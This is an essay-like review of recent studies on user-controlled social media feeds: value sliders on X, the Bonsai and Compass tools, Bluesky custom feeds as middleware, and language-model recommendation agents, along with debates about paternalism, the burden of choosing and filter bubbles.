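Both the language model and people make mistakes when scoring posts. On 4,562 posts that people had also rated, the model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while individual raters' scores differed from the average of the other raters' by 1.07 points.

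Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether users could recognise a feed ranked by their values. In their first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values. Each then made four comparisons between their own feed in X's order and a version ranked by a single value they held strongly. Participants identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

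In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They recognised their feeds 73% of the time if they had moved one slider and 62% if they had moved several. Some people who could move all 19 sliders complained about having too many options, while some who were limited to two or five disliked having to leave out values that mattered to them.

These results show that the sliders have a noticeable effect, which YouTube's buttons did not reliably have for Mozilla's volunteers. They don't show that people preferred the new feeds or would keep using them, because the experiments tested recognition in a single session. Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the new order barely correlated with X's (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. That conclusion goes too far, because X had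 already selected all the posts the system re-ranked, and that selection may have matched users' wishes better than X's order did.

### Describing a feed in sentences

Bonsai, a tool for the social network Bluesky, goes further and builds a whole feed from a description. A user might ask for research on quantum computing without political arguments. A language model turns the request into a list of sources and rules, which she can edit. It then scores posts against the rules from 0 to 10 and drops those that score 0. She also chooses how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the ranking.

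In *BONSAI*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026) gave 15 Bluesky users a tool for building their own feeds, for a median of 11 days. The participants built 36 feeds and set up 15 of them to filter something out. One wanted a feed with no mention of the United States, and others wanted researchers' papers without their politics. In a separate check, people rated 70% of the posts in a sample of these feeds as relevant, but thought the tool should have excluded another 7%.

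An unexpected benefit was that participants could "like" a post without worrying about how it would change their feed. On an engagement feed, someone who likes a friend's wedding photographs out of politeness may see more wedding posts. Likes don't affect the feed in Bonsai, so people can use them just to be kind. Some participants also felt less pressure over whom to follow, since following a colleague no longer filled their feed with the colleague's posts.

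Of the 15 participants, four put a lot of effort into their feeds and thought it worthwhile, and five were satisfied after a few small edits. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built another. One participant, who hoped to gain control without much effort, said, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control." All but one of the participants were academics, who are probably more used to defining what they are looking for than most people are.

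Controlling a feed is hard partly because people don't know what they need to specify. Someone who asks for funny posts may not think to mention whether she minds cruelty. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe a feed. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose and topics and the kinds of posts they would find useful. The others received similar written guidance and revised their descriptions alone.

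Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on their interview, 29% preferred the one based on their first description, and 23% had no preference. About half therefore liked the new feed no better than the first. Among people who revised their descriptions on their own, preferences split almost evenly, so good questions seem to help more than a second attempt.

### Keeping a feed on course

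Even if a user clearly describes the feed she wants, it can drift if the platform keeps learning from her clicks. Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, tries to prevent this. If she watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it offers to hide such clips in future. If she has asked for science videos and they fall below 6% of her feed over two days, Compass searches for more in a background tab, then watches and likes some of them on her behalf. This gives YouTube false evidence of her behavior so that it will recommend what she asked for. If that doesn't work, Compass inserts science videos into her feed directly.

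Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested Compass for ten days with 15 people, mostly recruited from a university. Eight used the full version. The other seven used a version without the prompts and automatic corrections, so they had to open a settings page to revise a request or steer the feed again.

| Average per person | Compass | Settings page |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions to existing requests | 11.5 | 0.14 |
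| Share of the feed that matched requests to see more | 49% | 20% |
| Share of watch time spent on matching videos | 59% | 21% |

The seven people with the settings page made one revision in total, and one person forgot the system existed. Each had received an hour's introduction and was being paid $80 to take part, so ordinary users would probably do even less. This fits the evidence that hardly anyone uses optional safety tools.

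Compass users felt more in control, and their feeds were no less varied. They also rated their time on the app as somewhat better spent, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Barua and colleagues treat all their results as suggestive because the groups were small.

The groups did not differ significantly in how well the system carried out requests to avoid something. In both versions, such a request set up a filter that stayed on without further attention. If larger trials confirm this, users may need much less continuing effort to keep unwanted posts out than to get more of what they want, provided the platform doesn't let the filter wear off.

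### Feeds made by other people

With middleware, users who don't want to build a feed can choose someone else's. In 2020 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues proposed middleware as a way to reduce the power of large platforms. A civil rights group might offer one ranking and a newspaper another, and users would pick the one they trusted.

Bluesky has let users control their own feeds since 2023. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe its custom feeds as the first large-scale example of middleware for recommendations. They interviewed 24 people who make feeds and two developers of feed-building tools, and analysed 88,302 feeds.

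Most of the interviewed makers' feeds collect posts that contain certain words or hashtags. Some makers set the rules and then leave them alone. Others welcome newcomers, remove spam and settle disputes. One compared the role to that of a librarian, who keeps the noise down and makes sure people put the books back.

Few Bluesky feeds have a large audience. Bluesky doesn't publish subscriber numbers, so Zhou and colleagues counted each feed's likes instead. About 44% of feeds had none. The median among the rest was three, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. Feed makers blamed Bluesky for doing little to help people find feeds. One had sent thousands of messages to potential readers, which worked but was not sustainable.

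The makers are unpaid hobbyists. One of the largest news feeds earned between $2,000 and $3,000 from ads in a year, and its maker gave away about half. The developer of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds had relied on about 150 sponsors and one $1,000 grant from Bluesky, but donations no longer covered server costs. If such a tool shut down, its users would lose their feeds unless the makers moved them elsewhere.

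Middleware has also moved less power away from the platform than its supporters hoped. Bluesky's own Discover feed can use data on clicks and views that most outside developers have lacked, though the company has begun to share more of it. Shortly before Zhou and colleagues finished their paper, a personalised "For You" feed became the most popular custom feed on the network. So when people can choose any feed, many choose one much like those the large platforms already provide. But they did choose it, unlike most users of a default ranking.

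Zhou and colleagues interviewed people who make feeds but not their readers, so the study can't show whether subscribers are happier or better informed. It does show that these feeds depend heavily on people who could stop at any time.

### An agent that works for the user

In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues propose replacing the platform's recommender with a language model agent that acts for the user. They argue that current systems damage the information environment through surveillance, concentrated power and weakened user agency, and that an agent could match content to the user's preferences while better respecting her privacy and autonomy. For example, she might ask it each morning for news of the council vote and anything funny, but nothing about illness. Because she had told the agent what she wanted, nobody would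 need to record how long she paused over each post.

The proposal is a moral argument, and Bonsai and Compass come closest to testing it. They suggest that a language model can turn requests into a reasonable feed, but that people may find it hard to say what they want. El Malki and colleagues think running large models on every post would be too slow and expensive for a big platform, and they expect cheaper models to do most of the ranking.

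An agent might also serve someone other than the user. A user who explains why she wants fewer posts about illness reveals more than she would by pressing a button. If the agent's maker sells advertising, or if Meta supplies the agent that chooses posts from Meta's apps, one company will again have both the information and a reason to misuse it. Lazar and colleagues' case is therefore much stronger for an agent the user pays for, or runs on her own device, than for one a platform gives her.

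### The burden of choosing

Choosing takes time, and as Gerald Dworkin pointed out in *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982), it also makes people responsible for choices they didn't have before. A Bonsai participant wanted to see less of a political conflict that was bad for their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when the people living through it couldn't tune it out. Another thought that every feed creates an echo chamber, but that "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". With an engagement feed, neither would have had to make the decision, and they might have felt less guilty.

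This is a reason not to force such choices on people, but a poor reason to withhold the controls, since someone who feels uneasy about filtering out a war can leave it in. Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) that making people choose when they would rather not can itself be paternalistic, because it overrides their wish to let someone else decide. A woman who ignores 19 sliders because she wants ten minutes of dog videos after a night shift is still exercising her autonomy.

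Most people will probably ignore optional controls. Trattner, who wants much stronger controls, accepts that these can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that few people use while keeping its profitable ranking for nearly everyone. A company accused of this could respond by publishing how many people use each control and how much it changes their feeds.

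### Would people shut themselves in?

Users who control their own feeds may create what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "epistemic bubbles", settings in which people don't hear relevant views because those views have been left out. Milli and colleagues' simulation with Twitter users gives this worry some support, since following people's stated wishes removed many posts by their political opponents.

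The trials of user controls are more encouraging. Compass didn't make feeds less diverse, and some Bonsai users discovered newspapers and people they would not otherwise have come across. When people set the value sliders, posts about the welfare of others gained more than posts about personal success. But the trials were short, and the volunteers may be unusually curious.

Whether a filter bubble matters depends on what it keeps out. Someone who filters out all posts about football loses nothing he needs, but if he filters out every report of his own party's corruption, he may vote for people he would otherwise reject, which affects other citizens too.

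Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that a platform could limit how far users can raise or lower a value compared with other users. A person could then see fewer posts about tolerance, but couldn't remove nearly all of them. This limit would bring back the problem that user control was supposed to solve, because the platform would again be overruling users for the sake of their outlook. They also suggest mixing in posts that express opposing values but that many people appreciate. This would be much easier to defend if the platform told users about it and let them turn it off.

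### Can a chosen curator be paternalistic?

Someone who subscribes to a custom feed still lets another person decide what she sees, and that person may be trying to do what is good for her. The maker of one popular Bluesky news feed wants to connect people with "actual news" instead of whatever happens to be free. The maker of a feed for academics keeps posts about the bombing of hospitals because they are medically relevant, even though they might offend some readers. Both makers are judging what readers ought to see, much as Facebook did when it demoted clickbait.

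The usual reply is that people exercise agency when they delegate a decision to someone they can dismiss. A woman who asks a well-read friend to choose her holiday books has decided how to choose them, and she can ask somebody else if she dislikes the friend's choices. On Dworkin's definition the friend isn't acting paternalistically, because the woman consented. Ryan's Victorian husband seems paternalistic despite his wife's consent, but the trouble with that marriage is how hard it would be for her to take the decisions back. A Bluesky user can drop a feed with a couple of taps and keep her account, friends and posts, which is much easier than leaving TikTok while all her friends are still on it.

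The option to drop a feed is little use to people who don't notice that it has changed. One feed maker turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. They had agreed to jokes, not to whatever replaced them, however worthy. Another maker pointed out that a feed could be sold to someone with an agenda and "no one would ever know". As Bluesky shares more data with developers, makers may also learn more about their readers than the readers would like. Regulators and journalists scrutinize large platforms but are unlikely to examine a feed with 40 readers.

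Most custom feeds don't reveal their rules. Zhou and colleagues note that publishing exact keywords would help spammers get their posts into a feed, and suggest showing readers examples of what the feed includes and leaves out. Bluesky could also notify subscribers when a feed's owner or description changes. With both measures, the reply would be convincing for most custom feeds, because readers would know what they had delegated and when to reconsider.

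Delegating to one trusted curator also takes far less effort than setting 19 sliders, but the user still has to choose the curator. A new Bluesky user who has never heard of custom feeds, and scrolls through Discover because it was there when she opened the app, hasn't delegated anything.
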